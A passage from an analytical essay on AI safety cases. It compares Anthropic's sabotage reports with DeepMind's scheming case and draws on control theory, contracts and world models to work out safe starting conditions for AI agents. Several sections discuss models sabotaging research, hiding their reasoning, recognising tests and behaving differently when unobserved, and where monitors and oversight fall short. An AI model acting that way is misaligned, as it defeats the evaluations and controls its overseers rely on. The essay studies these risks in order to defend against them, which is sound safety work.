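| Many forms of monitoring show what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful visibility | Yes |
| People take part in critical safety and security research | Models do nearly all the work without regular expert review | No |
| Hidden backdoors are hard to insert | A comparable model inserts one that works | Partly |
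| The model's weights are hard to steal | A comparable model copies them out | Partly |
| No major government relies heavily on Claude | Credible evidence of heavy reliance on AI appears | No |
| No other major AI developer uses Claude at scale (pilot only) | Credible evidence appears that one does | No |
| Progress is gradual | A model has five times as much reinforcement learning, or a gain equal to five times the compute | Yes |
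| The model cannot defeat outside safeguards (Opus 4.6 only) | It scores above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of secretly completing a harmful task | Yes |

Six of these conditions include a number. For example, suppose a model fails 90 per cent of its sabotage attempts in a test. If a new method cut the failure rate to under 45 per cent, and the improvement seemed genuine, Anthropic would have reason to doubt that its tests show what the model can do.

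Anthropic says that reaching one of these numbers could undermine the claim unless further investigation resolves the doubt. Some of the numbers also require judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as "meaningful visibility" for 25 people, and there is no standard unit for three months of progress.

The fivefold limit applies to the increase in training between each model and the previous one covered by the same report. Two successive fourfold increases would therefore stay within the limit, although together they multiply the amount of training by 16. They would probably exceed the limit on reasoning progress, because Anthropic measures that progress from the model the report assesses.

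Anthropic applied the pilot's list to three newer models. Claude Opus 4.1 met the conditions after a lighter audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, mainly because both were better at recognising tests and Sonnet 4.5 was also more capable. The list has no threshold for recognising tests, so Anthropic excluded the two models by judgement. The decision is still useful evidence that the scope statement can rule models out, including ones Anthropic had already released.

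For six of the thirteen conditions, Anthropic wrote only that the release of Opus 4.1 did not change them. Several of the six concern the model's surroundings, such as how heavily governments rely on Claude. These can stop holding between releases, so checking the conditions only when a new model comes out isn't enough.

### How the conditions changed

Between the two reports, Anthropic dropped the condition that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale. In the pilot, Anthropic did not expect such companies to use Claude regularly for sensitive internal work. In the later report, it expected some frontier AI developers to use Opus 4.6 substantially, and it downgraded limited use by competitors from a moderate to a weak source of reassurance. The old condition was probably no longer realistic. Anthropic still assessed the risk of sabotage at other developers, but the new list does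 not mention that an earlier assessment had depended on the dropped condition.

Some of the wording became looser too. Both reports allow small-scale use of a new model before its audit is complete. The pilot required "hands-on human oversight" for any actions with real-world effects, whereas the later report requires "meaningful oversight or monitoring", which an automated monitor might satisfy. A new audit finding also has to be "major" to count against the later assessment. But Anthropic also tightened the later report by adding that discovering new weaknesses in its own security would count against the claims about backdoors and stolen weights.

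Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has a much wider scope, covering the company's activities as a whole, including models it uses only internally, and four kinds of catastrophic risk. The analysis still focuses mainly on Opus 4.6, with shorter discussions of other models. Anthropic expects to publish such a report every three to six months, so each assessment applies for roughly that long.

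In that report, Anthropic also describes how the risk of sabotage depends on how models are used. It considers serious harm very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical work and people closely review their output, and highly plausible if models routinely do significant technical work with very little oversight. Opus 4.6 falls between these extremes. It can do many tasks that would take a specialist hours, though not with full reliability, and Anthropic uses it both with and without human operators.

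### METR's review of the pilot

METR, an independent evaluator, had access to unredacted drafts and internal evidence for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low, that Opus 4.1 met the stated conditions, and that the conclusion would hold for other models that met them.

METR's main objections concern conditions that Anthropic left vague. For instance, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on "complex" tasks. METR wanted a clearer definition of complexity, perhaps based on task length. METR also thought the argument doesn't apply to simple reasoning. A model might learn to recognise a test, or to pursue a bad goal, without writing any of this down, so monitoring its written reasoning would reveal little.

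How complex an act of sabotage has to be also depends on the model's environment. METR noted that current models might be able to interfere with safety research or training data if a company took no precautions, and that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of doing so.

METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions that METR's assessment depended on. One was that there was no known reason for the model's written reasoning to look misleadingly innocent, for instance because training had penalised the model for writing down misaligned thoughts. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This correction might not have happened if METR had not written the assumption down.

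METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers, so readers know what METR wanted to assume but not which assumptions Anthropic confirmed. Some measurable conditions are also hard to check from outside. METR relied partly on redacted information to conclude that Opus 4.1 was within scope, and it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had grown between models.

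### Conditions before and after deployment

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that most safety cases for frontier AI start too late. These cases begin with a finished model, and their evidence that it is safe to deploy is that tests have found no serious problem. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft, for example, is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its design, not only because it didn't crash in tests.

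On this view, a safety case should also include conditions on how the developer built the model. For example, if the case relies on the developer having removed information about weapons from the training data, it doesn't cover a later version trained on unfiltered data. The DeepMind reviewers similarly object that, without controls on changes, test results for one version don't establish anything about the next.

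The York criticism applies more strongly to DeepMind's case than to Anthropic's reports. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic argues that its training tasks are too narrow to reward a model for seeking power. It had an earlier model, Opus 4.5, rate each training environment for this danger on a scale from 0 to 100, and no rating exceeded 18. This is evidence about development, but fairly weak evidence, because it depends on one Claude model's judgement of how Anthropic trains another. The rating program also failed on a small minority of environments.

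### The system in its context

A customer who builds a frontier model into a product needs a description of the whole product, not just the model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) calls this the *system-in-context*, which covers the system to be deployed and the environment in which it operates. The paper treats it as one of four things a decision-maker has to understand, along with the safety argument, the decision itself, and the reasons for framing the decision that way.

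The researchers tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They started from DeepMind's safety case on scheming but dropped its premise about oversight. They also examined timing, including what happens if the model becomes more capable while the claim is in force. Faulty code may also already be in robots that customers have bought, so switching off the agent would not remove the danger.

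The team found that describing the system and examining the safety argument led them to change both. They devised tests of whether a decision-maker can explain the system, predict its behaviour and challenge the argument, but nobody has taken these tests yet. The exercise therefore shows that a company could write such a description, but not that doing so would improve its decisions. The team also notes that customers would benefit from safety cases for the underlying models, which developers do not currently provide.

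### Vague limits in company frameworks

Some of the vagueness comes from companies' general safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18 per cent, and scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

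All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, which is also a problem in DeepMind's case. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so they could accept more risk when those competitors become less careful.

Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, so a company's practice may be better or worse than its score. Henry Papadatos, one of those colleagues, also helped conceive the DeepMind review, so the two assessments are not fully independent. But METR also found some of the same vagueness in Anthropic's pilot, while agreeing with the overall conclusion.

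The table compares the conditions in DeepMind's case with those in Anthropic's two sabotage reports. "Implied" means the argument depends on a condition the developer describes only in outline.

| Condition | DeepMind's scheming case | Anthropic's sabotage reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Stated: Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors | Stated: Opus 4 or 4.6, and later models that meet the listed conditions |
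| Scaffold, tools and memory | Missing | Implied by descriptions of internal tools and monitoring |
| Place of use | Implied: "internal deployment", without clear limits | Stated for Anthropic itself, less precise for governments and other companies |
| Human oversight | Implied: at least as effective as for employees | Stated, partly in numbers |
| Harm | Missing: no definition of "severe" | Stated in words, without a numerical threshold |
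| Deliberate misuse by people | Missing: unclear whether the case covers it | Stated: outside the scope |
| Duration | Stated: about four months | Implied: until a listed condition fails |
| Changes that would void the claim | Missing | Stated: thirteen conditions in each report, some measurable |

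## Whether a safe starting set can be written for an AI deployment

DeepMind and Anthropic stated the conditions of their safety claims in words. To turn such statements into a safe starting set, a developer would need a state, dynamics, a failure set, actions that can prevent failure, limits on disturbances, and a way to observe the state. The designer of the braking car has all of these. For a frontier model, some are easy to supply and others are missing.

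### What a developer can supply

The state of a deployment includes far more than the model.

| Part of the state | What a developer can record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact weights and settings | How an update will change behaviour |
| Tools and permissions | Which tools, accounts and limits the agent has | What a tool can set off in other systems |
| Memory | The stored text and files | Which of them will affect a later action |
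| Safeguards | Which monitors are running | Whether they would catch a new kind of attack |
| Users | Account details and past messages | Intentions and skill |

A developer could keep the middle column in a configuration file. Tuan and Sanyal propose a certificate that ties test results to one version of an agent, so an updated agent needs a new one. But even a complete record of the model and its text would leave out the people and systems that determine what the model's actions lead to. For example, Pandya and colleagues count a user's tolerance for risk, which no log contains, as part of the true state of the world.

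The dynamics can be written down for only some parts of a deployment. *Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) uses an older classification of the things software deals with. Causal domains, such as a payment service, react predictably. Lexical domains are stored information, such as manuals. Biddable domains are mostly people, who can refuse a request. A developer can write an exact rule for a payment, which lowers the balance by the amount paid, but can only list the ways a person might react. Developers also have no short formula for what a language model will do over its next hundred actions. Tuan and Sanyal note that the usual methods for checking multi-agent systems assume well-defined transition functions, which agents based on language models lack.

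A failure set is easiest to write when a computer already measures the harm. In Pandya and colleagues' example, a shopping assistant must keep the user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living, so the margin to failure is the balance minus that cost. Deception has no such measure, and neither does the "severe harm" that DeepMind's case left undefined.

An operator can intervene by refusing an action, revoking a password or shutting the agent down. How early the operator can intervene depends on the agent's autonomy. Tuan and Sanyal define four levels, from an agent that needs approval for every action to one that reports only after acting. Every intervention takes time, and none can recall an email that someone has already read.

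Limits on disturbances are much weaker for an AI deployment than for the car. An engineer can measure the steepest slope on a road. A developer can cap the length and number of a user's messages, but there is no similar cap on what the messages mean. Web pages and tool results can also carry instructions.

Some variables can be observed more reliably than others. A developer can log every message and tool call, and can also record the model's internal activity, which a customer usually can't. But logs can mislead. Park warns that an agent may take a service's success message as proof that an action, such as a booking or payment, went through when it didn't.

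The ingredients are therefore most complete where software itself records and enforces the variables, as it does for balances, file permissions and spending limits.

### An agent with a budget

Suppose an agent buys supplies from a company account and can spend 0, 1 or 2 units at each step. A balance of 0 or less counts as failure. An operator can order the payment service to block all spending, but the order takes effect only after the current step and the next one.

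If the agent can choose not to spend, every balance of 1 or more is safe. This set of balances is the viability kernel with the agent as the controller. It depends only on what the agent can do, so it is the same for a careful agent and for one that always spends as much as it can.

In testing, the agent never spent more than 1 unit per step. If that holds and the operator orders the block immediately, the agent can spend 2 more units before the block takes effect, so a balance of 3 or more is safe. Without the order, an agent that keeps spending 1 unit per step will eventually empty any account.

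In the worst case, the agent spends 2 units in each of the two remaining steps, so the balance must be at least 5. Balances of 5 or more form the robust kernel, with the operator as the controller and the agent's spending as the disturbance. The operator may wait a step before giving the order only if the balance is at least 7, so that it will still be at least 5 afterwards.

| Claim | Safe balances |
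|---|---|
| The agent is able to avoid failure | 1 or more |
| The agent will not cause failure if it spends as it did in testing and the operator acts now | 3 or more |
| The operator can prevent failure whatever the agent spends | 5 or more |

At a balance of 4, the first two claims are true and the third is false. A company that worries about a misaligned or hijacked agent needs the third to be true. If it relied on the viability kernel instead, it would accept a starting balance of 1, even though the agent can cause failure from there in a single step.

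The balance alone is not the whole state, because an order may already be on its way.

| Situation at the start of a step | Lowest safe balance in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Spending is blocked | 1 |
| The operator gave the order one step ago | 3 |
| The operator has given no order | 5 |

A balance of 4 is therefore safe if the operator gave the order one step ago, but not if the operator is still considering it. If the balance report is always one step old, the true balance may be 2 units lower than reported. The operator then has to give the order by the time the report shows 7, and may wait only if it shows 9 or more.

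If the agent can spend up to *m* units per step and has *d* steps before the block works, the lowest safe balance is *md* + 1. Halving either the spending limit or the delay lowers that balance from 5 to 3 here.

### Weakest preconditions and contracts

Computer scientists have long done this kind of calculation for programs. In 1975, Edsger Dijkstra introduced the *weakest precondition*, written wp(*P*, *R*), which describes all the starting states from which a program *P* is certain to finish in a state that satisfies the requirement *R*. It is called "weakest" because it excludes no starting state that guarantees this result.

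To find it, a programmer works backwards from the requirement. Let *b* be the balance and let a step be a payment of 0, 1 or 2 units. Since nobody knows which amount the agent will choose, all three have to give an acceptable result:

wp(step, *b* ≥ 1) = (*b* ≥ 3)

wp(step; step, *b* ≥ 1) = wp(step, *b* ≥ 3) = (*b* ≥ 5).

This is the same as the worst-case answer. An agent that runs indefinitely has no final step to work back from, so programmers look for an *invariant*, a condition that every step preserves. Once spending is blocked, *b* ≥ 1 is an invariant because the balance no longer changes.

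The calculation treats the language model as an unknown choice among three amounts. Working backwards through the model itself would be harder. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools.

An *assume-guarantee contract* divides such an argument among the parts of a system. Each part guarantees something, provided that its surroundings behave in a stated way. In the budget example, the payment service assumes that it receives orders promptly. It guarantees that it spends at most 2 units per step and that, once it receives the order, it blocks payments after the current step and one more. The operator assumes that the balance reports are correct and guarantees that it gives the order whenever the balance is below 7. Together these contracts keep the balance above 0 from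 any start of 5 or more. Neither contract makes any assumption about the language model, so the company can replace the model.

Park describes the same kind of argument with the formula *S*, *K* ⊢ *R*. The specification *S* and the knowledge of the surroundings *K* must together imply the requirement *R*. Here *S* is the operator's rule, *K* includes the spending limit and the delay, and *R* is a balance above 0. If *K* is wrong and the agent can spend 3 units per step, the account can fail even if the operator follows the rule. From 7, the balance could fall to 4 before the operator gives the order, and the agent could then spend 6 more.

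### Contracts for an agent based on a language model

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply contracts to agents. Their example is a care robot that a caregiver asks to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. Three layers check the robot's plan:

1. The *user layer* compares the plan with the instructions and rules before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours.
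2. The *operational layer* uses sensors to check whether the surroundings are within the operational design domain. It blocks Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and allows a dim corridor at limited speed.
3. The *functional layer* checks the robot's movements as they happen. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check could replace all three, because the necessary information arrives at different times. This is plausible, since checking a written plan can't reveal that a person will enter the corridor an hour later. But their proof that three layers are the minimum depends on how they define the three kinds of safety, and they report no experiment with the design.

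The contracts are probabilistic. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the probabilities that the three layers keep their guarantees, then

Pr(safe) ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2.

If each of the three layers works in 99 per cent of runs, the system is safe in at least 97 per cent. This bound can be very pessimistic when layers fail together. Suppose a single fault disables all three layers in 10 per cent of runs and nothing else goes wrong. The system is safe in 90 per cent of runs, but the bound gives only 70 per cent. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the correct 90 per cent, because the first layer works in 90 per cent of runs and the other two always work when it does.

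Bensalem and colleagues also give a formula that adds the probabilities of each pair of layers failing together to the simple bound. They present it as another lower bound, but in this example it gives 100 per cent, which is too high because the formula leaves out a correction for all three layers failing at once. The mistake matters because several layers may use the same language model and so share its faults.

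The probabilities are also hard to estimate. The same instruction can produce different plans, and each step depends on earlier ones, so the usual statistics for independent samples don't apply. After a model update, the contracts can stay the same, but someone has to estimate the probabilities again.

In an ordinary contract, a broken assumption removes the guarantee completely. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer a guarantee that weakens in proportion to the violation. This is easy for the budget, because each extra unit the agent can spend per step raises the lowest safe balance by 2. It would be harder for language, because it would require a measure of the distance between two meanings or plans, and they acknowledge that no adequate one exists. Their design also doesn't cover agents that mislead one another through messages with no openly malicious instruction.

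### The demand for a world model

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues. It requires three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In control theory, these correspond to the dynamics, the complement of the failure set, and the computation of a safe set. A defence of the approach, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, explains that the verifier also determines the envelope in which the system will continue to operate safely.

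In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers proved properties of the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. According to one analysis he quotes, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

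Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To predict precisely whether a new virus would harm people, a program might have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. For misinformation, the modeller wouldn't know whose minds to include. A precise simulation would also need data about its starting conditions that nobody can collect. Hatfield-Dodds adds that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

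The best reply is that a world model can be true without being precise. The defence compares this to a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The budget calculation similarly needs an upper limit on spending and a lower limit on the balance, but not a prediction of what the agent will buy. A comment on Dickson's essay also notes that some actual proposals are narrower than the ones Dickson attacks. For instance, proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain listed pathogens doesn't require a simulated human body.

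This answers the objection about starting data fairly well, but a list of pathogens leaves out new ones, and a model with very loose limits may leave no safe starting states. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supports research on verifiable world models but describes them as "challenging to construct".

A coarse model with a finite number of states is often more practical. Baheri and Wei's file-system certificate used a few yes-or-no facts and covered any agent that could take only the permitted actions. Such a model is false in its details, but Barrett and colleagues allow a safety case to use simplifications that are "true enough" for the decision, if someone shows that they are. According to *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), programs can already learn world models whose simplification error is measurable.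 If predicted spending could be off by up to half a unit per step, for example, the company could cover the error over two steps by requiring 6 units instead of 5.

That margin is sound only if the error stays within the limit in real use. A model that predicts well on average may still be wrong in the rare state that leads to harm. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) likewise concludes that accurate prediction alone doesn't show that a world model is safe.

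Experience with the full approach is still limited. The British research agency ARIA backs a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million, and Dalrymple was its first director. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme had extended its tools beyond the control of physical systems because frontier AI was advancing faster than expected. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the agency cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications to physical systems and moved the programme's main focus to cybersecurity.

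These reasons don't suggest that the world models had failed. Software is also a better place to start, since much of the system's surroundings is code. But the change means fewer tests in the physical settings that Dickson doubts most. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann expects that as AI agents write more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. Dickson therefore seems too pessimistic in doubting that AI progress would help with proofs in time, but the objection about matching the model to the world remains.

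### Hidden state and test-awareness

Even with a good model of the surroundings, an operator may be unable to tell a safe state from an unsafe one. Suppose the operator can see only whether the balance is 1 to 3, 4 to 6, or 7 to 9. The middle band includes 4, which is unsafe, so a cautious operator has to treat 5 and 6 as unsafe too, and the safe set now starts at 7. This inner approximation contains no unsafe balances, but the company has to keep more money in the account.

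Some loss of this kind is unavoidable for complex systems. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no finite verifier can recognise every compliant case of arbitrarily high complexity, even with unlimited computing power. A verifier can still be right whenever it approves a case, as long as it may reject some safe ones.

A more troublesome hidden variable is whether the model classifies its situation as a test. Suppose the agent spends at most 1 unit per step when it does and 2 otherwise. Starting from a balance of 3, it would pass every test but overdraw the account in real use. Even 13,809 successful test runs would not reveal the problem.

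Models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rate how likely transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real uses were to be tests. The weakest models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen real use 76 per cent of the time. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 89 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best.

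Part of this may come from recognising writing styles. Which model produced the real-use transcripts explained about 11 per cent of the variation in scores, and Li and colleagues could only partly correct for this. They also measured what models can do when asked, not whether models think about tests unprompted or act differently because of them.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to do so. Adjusting the model's internal activity could make it behave during a test as it did with real users. The same paper cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. However, a model may recognise a test without saying so,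 and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research suggesting that this can also make models behave more safely.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that this problem has already led an outside evaluator to decline to judge a frontier model's alignment, because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results seemed unreliable. The paper also found that, in all six models it examined, a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity. A developer could use such a classifier to observe part of the hidden state, but it shows only that the model represents the difference, not how that difference will affect its behavior.

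A safety claim that doesn't rely on the model's behaviour avoids this problem. The 5-unit requirement already allows for the agent spending 2 units at any step, so it holds whether or not the agent recognises tests. The company can also limit the agent's permissions. If the payment service blocks the agent from spending more than 1 unit per step, that limit makes balances of 3 units or more safe, however the agent behaved in testing.

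*Containment Verification* (2026) develops this idea for software agents, with proofs about the point through which all of an agent's actions must pass. The guarantee fails if the agent has another route, such as a saved credit card. It also doesn't cover the content of the agent's writing. Limits on permissions therefore work better for actions than for words, since an agent that can't make a large payment might still persuade an employee to make one.

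### When no starting state is safe

A robust set shrinks as the designer allows stronger disturbances, and it can become empty. Suppose the company account can hold at most 10 units. If the agent can spend up to 4 units per step, balances of 9 and 10 are safe. At 5 units per step, the lowest safe balance would be 11, which is more than the account can hold, so the set is empty. The set is also empty if an attacker can stop the operator's order from ever arriving, even if the agent can spend only 1 unit per step. Soatto and colleagues' results suggest that the set may also be empty for a chatbot without safeguards.

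If the set is empty, the current controls cannot provide the promised protection, and the calculation shows what would have to change. With the 10-unit account and a limit of 5 units per step, the company could shorten the delay so that the agent has only the current step before the block takes effect. Balances of 6 or more would then be safe. The company could also lower the spending limit, or stop promising safety against attackers who can intercept orders.

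The company could instead accept a small probability of failure. Suppose that at each step the agent has a 1 per cent chance of spending 2 units, and otherwise spends no more than 1. The operator gives the order immediately, and the agent has two steps left. The middle column of the table assumes that the two steps are independent, and the last column allows any relation between them.

| Starting balance | Highest risk if steps are independent | Highest risk otherwise |
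|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.99% | 2% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

From a start of 3 units, one payment of 2 units can be enough to cause failure, while from 4 it takes two. Two such payments in a row are very unlikely if the steps are independent, but a hidden instruction on a web page could cause both, which makes the risk from 4 a hundred times as high. The figures for 3 and 4 don't hold against an attacker who can place that instruction at will, so the company would still need to start with 5 units.

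## What happens at the boundary and outside it

A system can be outside the conditions of its safety claim without being dangerous. When snow takes a car outside its operational design domain (ODD), the argument for its safety no longer applies, but the car may still drive well. Similarly, when Anthropic excluded Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the conclusion of its pilot sabotage report, the model lost one argument for its safety, but the exclusion was not evidence that the model was dangerous.

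Leaving the exact viability kernel is far more serious, because failure is then unavoidable. But a system just outside an inner approximation or a robust kernel may still avoid failure.

A *fallback* is what the system does when it leaves, or is about to leave, the conditions its safety claim covers. It has to start while the system is still in a state from which that particular fallback works, so a monitor has to detect the approaching boundary early enough to leave time for the switch. The fallback then has to bring the system to a state where it can safely stay.

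### How much margin a delay uses up

The safety value function gives the braking car's margin in metres. At 24 metres per second without braking, the car loses 24 metres of margin every second, so it loses 12 metres if half a second passes between the alarm and full braking. The alarm therefore has to go off when the margin is 12 metres, which happens 60 metres from the wall. If the alarm went off at a margin of zero, the car would start braking 36 metres from the wall and hit it at 12 metres per second (43 km/h).

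This assumes that the car coasts during the delay. If the software might accelerate the car by 3 metres per second every second, the car would gain speed and need more distance to stop, so it could lose 18.6 metres of margin in the same half-second. A designer who doesn't trust the software has to use the larger figure.

The monitor's own errors require more margin. Suppose the car coasts during the delay and the speedometer shows 24 metres per second.

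| Reason for extra margin | Metres |
|---|---|
| Full braking begins half a second after the alarm | 12.0 |
| The monitor checks only every tenth of a second | 2.4 |
| The distance sensor may read up to 2 metres too high | 2.0 |
| The speedometer may read up to 0.5 metres per second too low | 2.3 |
| Total | 18.7 |

The alarm now has to go off when the sensor shows about 67 metres. These allowances cover only errors that the designer has thought of and can limit. If the software assumes a dry road and the road is wet, the car needs another 48 metres, far more than the whole table provides.

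A monitor that checks only the next step warns too late, as Pandya and colleagues found when they tested one. For the braking car, a monitor that predicts one second ahead gives no alarm until the car is 24 metres from the wall. Even if the brakes respond at once, the car then hits the wall at 17 metres per second. To warn in time, the monitor has to look at least

*v*/(2*a*) + *τ*

seconds ahead, where *v* is the speed, *a* the maximum deceleration and *τ* the delay. That is 2.5 seconds at 24 metres per second and 3 seconds at 30.

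AI developers face a related problem when people divide a harmful project into harmless-looking requests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days so that it can look for patterns across requests. It had already caught several attacks that used compromised accounts, and only by looking for such patterns. Keeping the data should help a monitor recognise a long campaign, but it can prevent harm only if the early requests contain enough evidence of the project's purpose.

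Very wide margins also make the filter interfere when nothing is wrong. The engineers behind the F-16's automatic recovery system ranked "do not impede" the pilot above avoiding collisions, partly because pilots would not accept a system that kept interrupting them. After launching its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic retrained the classifier that blocks dangerous biology requests so that it would trigger on far fewer harmless ones. Moving the boundary this way makes the model more useful, but the developer then has to check that the classifier still catches harmful requests near it.

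### Switching back and forth

A safety filter also needs a rule for handing control back. Suppose the brakes now respond at once, but the designer still requires a margin equal to half a second's travel, *v*/2 metres. At 24 metres per second, the filter brakes when the margin falls to 12 metres. Full braking keeps the margin at 12 while the speed drops, so the required margin falls below 12 almost immediately and the filter releases the brakes. The car then coasts and loses margin until the filter brakes again. The filter would switch the brakes on and off as fast as its electronics allowed, which would be unpleasant for passengers and could damage the brakes.

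Engineers prevent this with *hysteresis*, which means using different thresholds for switching on and off. A household thermostat, for example, might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The car's filter could start braking when the margin falls to *v*/2 and release the brakes only when it exceeds *v*/2 by a chosen gap. The table assumes that the car coasts whenever the filter releases the brakes.

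| Gap | Separate periods of braking | Final distance from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 6 | 2 metres |
| 6 metres | 2 | 6 metres |
| 12 metres | 1 | 12 metres |

With a wider gap, the filter switches less often but keeps control for longer each time. The gap also has to be larger than the random variation in the sensor readings. If the measured margin jumps up and down by a metre, a gap of half a metre won't stop the alternation.

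A smooth filter avoids the switch altogether. It can use the control barrier condition, under which the margin *V* may fall by at most *αV* per second. The car then has to brake at a rate of at least

*a*(1 − *αV*/*v*).

With *α* = 1 and a speed of 24 metres per second, the filter requires no braking at a margin of 24 metres. It requires a deceleration of 3 at 12 metres, 4.5 at 6 metres and the full 6 at zero. If the driver is already braking harder than that, the filter does nothing. Its disadvantage is that it starts to intervene 72 metres from the wall, whereas a switching filter can wait until 60 metres. Like a switching filter, it also needs extra margin for any delay in the brakes.

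Smooth adjustment works for braking because the car can brake a little, but many of an AI agent's actions have no partial version. An agent can't half send an email or half delete a file, so its filter has to allow the action, replace it or block it.

### The minimal risk condition

In automated driving, a fallback should bring the car to what SAE's J3016 standard calls the *minimal risk condition*, a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At automation level 3, the car can first prompt a human driver to take over, but at level 4, which includes robotaxis, it has to reach that condition without relying on a driver.

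UN Regulation 157 requires a level 3 car that keeps its lane on motorways to ask the driver to take over when its permitted conditions end. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds and then begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it should brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. If the car knows beforehand that the conditions will end, for example because the motorway ends, it must ask early enough that it can still stop before then if the driver doesn't respond.

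At 24 metres per second, the car covers 240 metres in the ten seconds the driver has to react, and another 72 while braking. It therefore has to prompt the driver to take over at least 312 metres before the motorway ends, which is more than six times its shortest stopping distance.

Fog or heavy rain may come without such notice. The car may then spend ten seconds waiting for the driver and six seconds braking in conditions it was not designed for. Its safety claim has to include those 16 seconds, or there is no argument that the fallback is safe.

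Robotaxis have no driver, but they can request help from remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 homes and businesses and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's robotaxis can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company reported that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation before proceeding. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waiting at junctions added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and later said that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

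Waiting for confirmation was a cautious choice for each car, and it would have caused little trouble on an ordinary day, but it relied on few cars needing help at the same time. That condition failed for the whole fleet during a city-wide power cut, and testing one car at a time would not have revealed the problem. A California law that took effect in July 2026 addresses a related need by letting emergency officials tell companies to keep their driverless cars out of an area.

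Moving to a safer place to stop can also cause harm. In October 2023, a driverless car from the company Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, but its software mistook the crash for a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is usually better than blocking a lane, but here the car needed to stay where it was, and the software chose the wrong fallback because it had misjudged the state it was in.

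### When stopping or refusing is not safe

Stopping an AI agent halfway through a task can cause harm, even though software doesn't crash into anything when it pauses. If a monitor stops an agent after it has cancelled a patient's old drug but before it has ordered the new one, the patient has neither. A designer can avoid this by making the two changes a single transaction, which the computer either completes or undoes. Otherwise, before the agent takes the first step, the monitor has to check that there will be a safe way to stop after that step.

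A chatbot's usual fallback is to refuse. This works well when someone asks for help with a weapon, because it keeps the model from giving dangerous instructions. It works badly when someone has swallowed poison and asks what to do, since refusing may not prevent the user's death.

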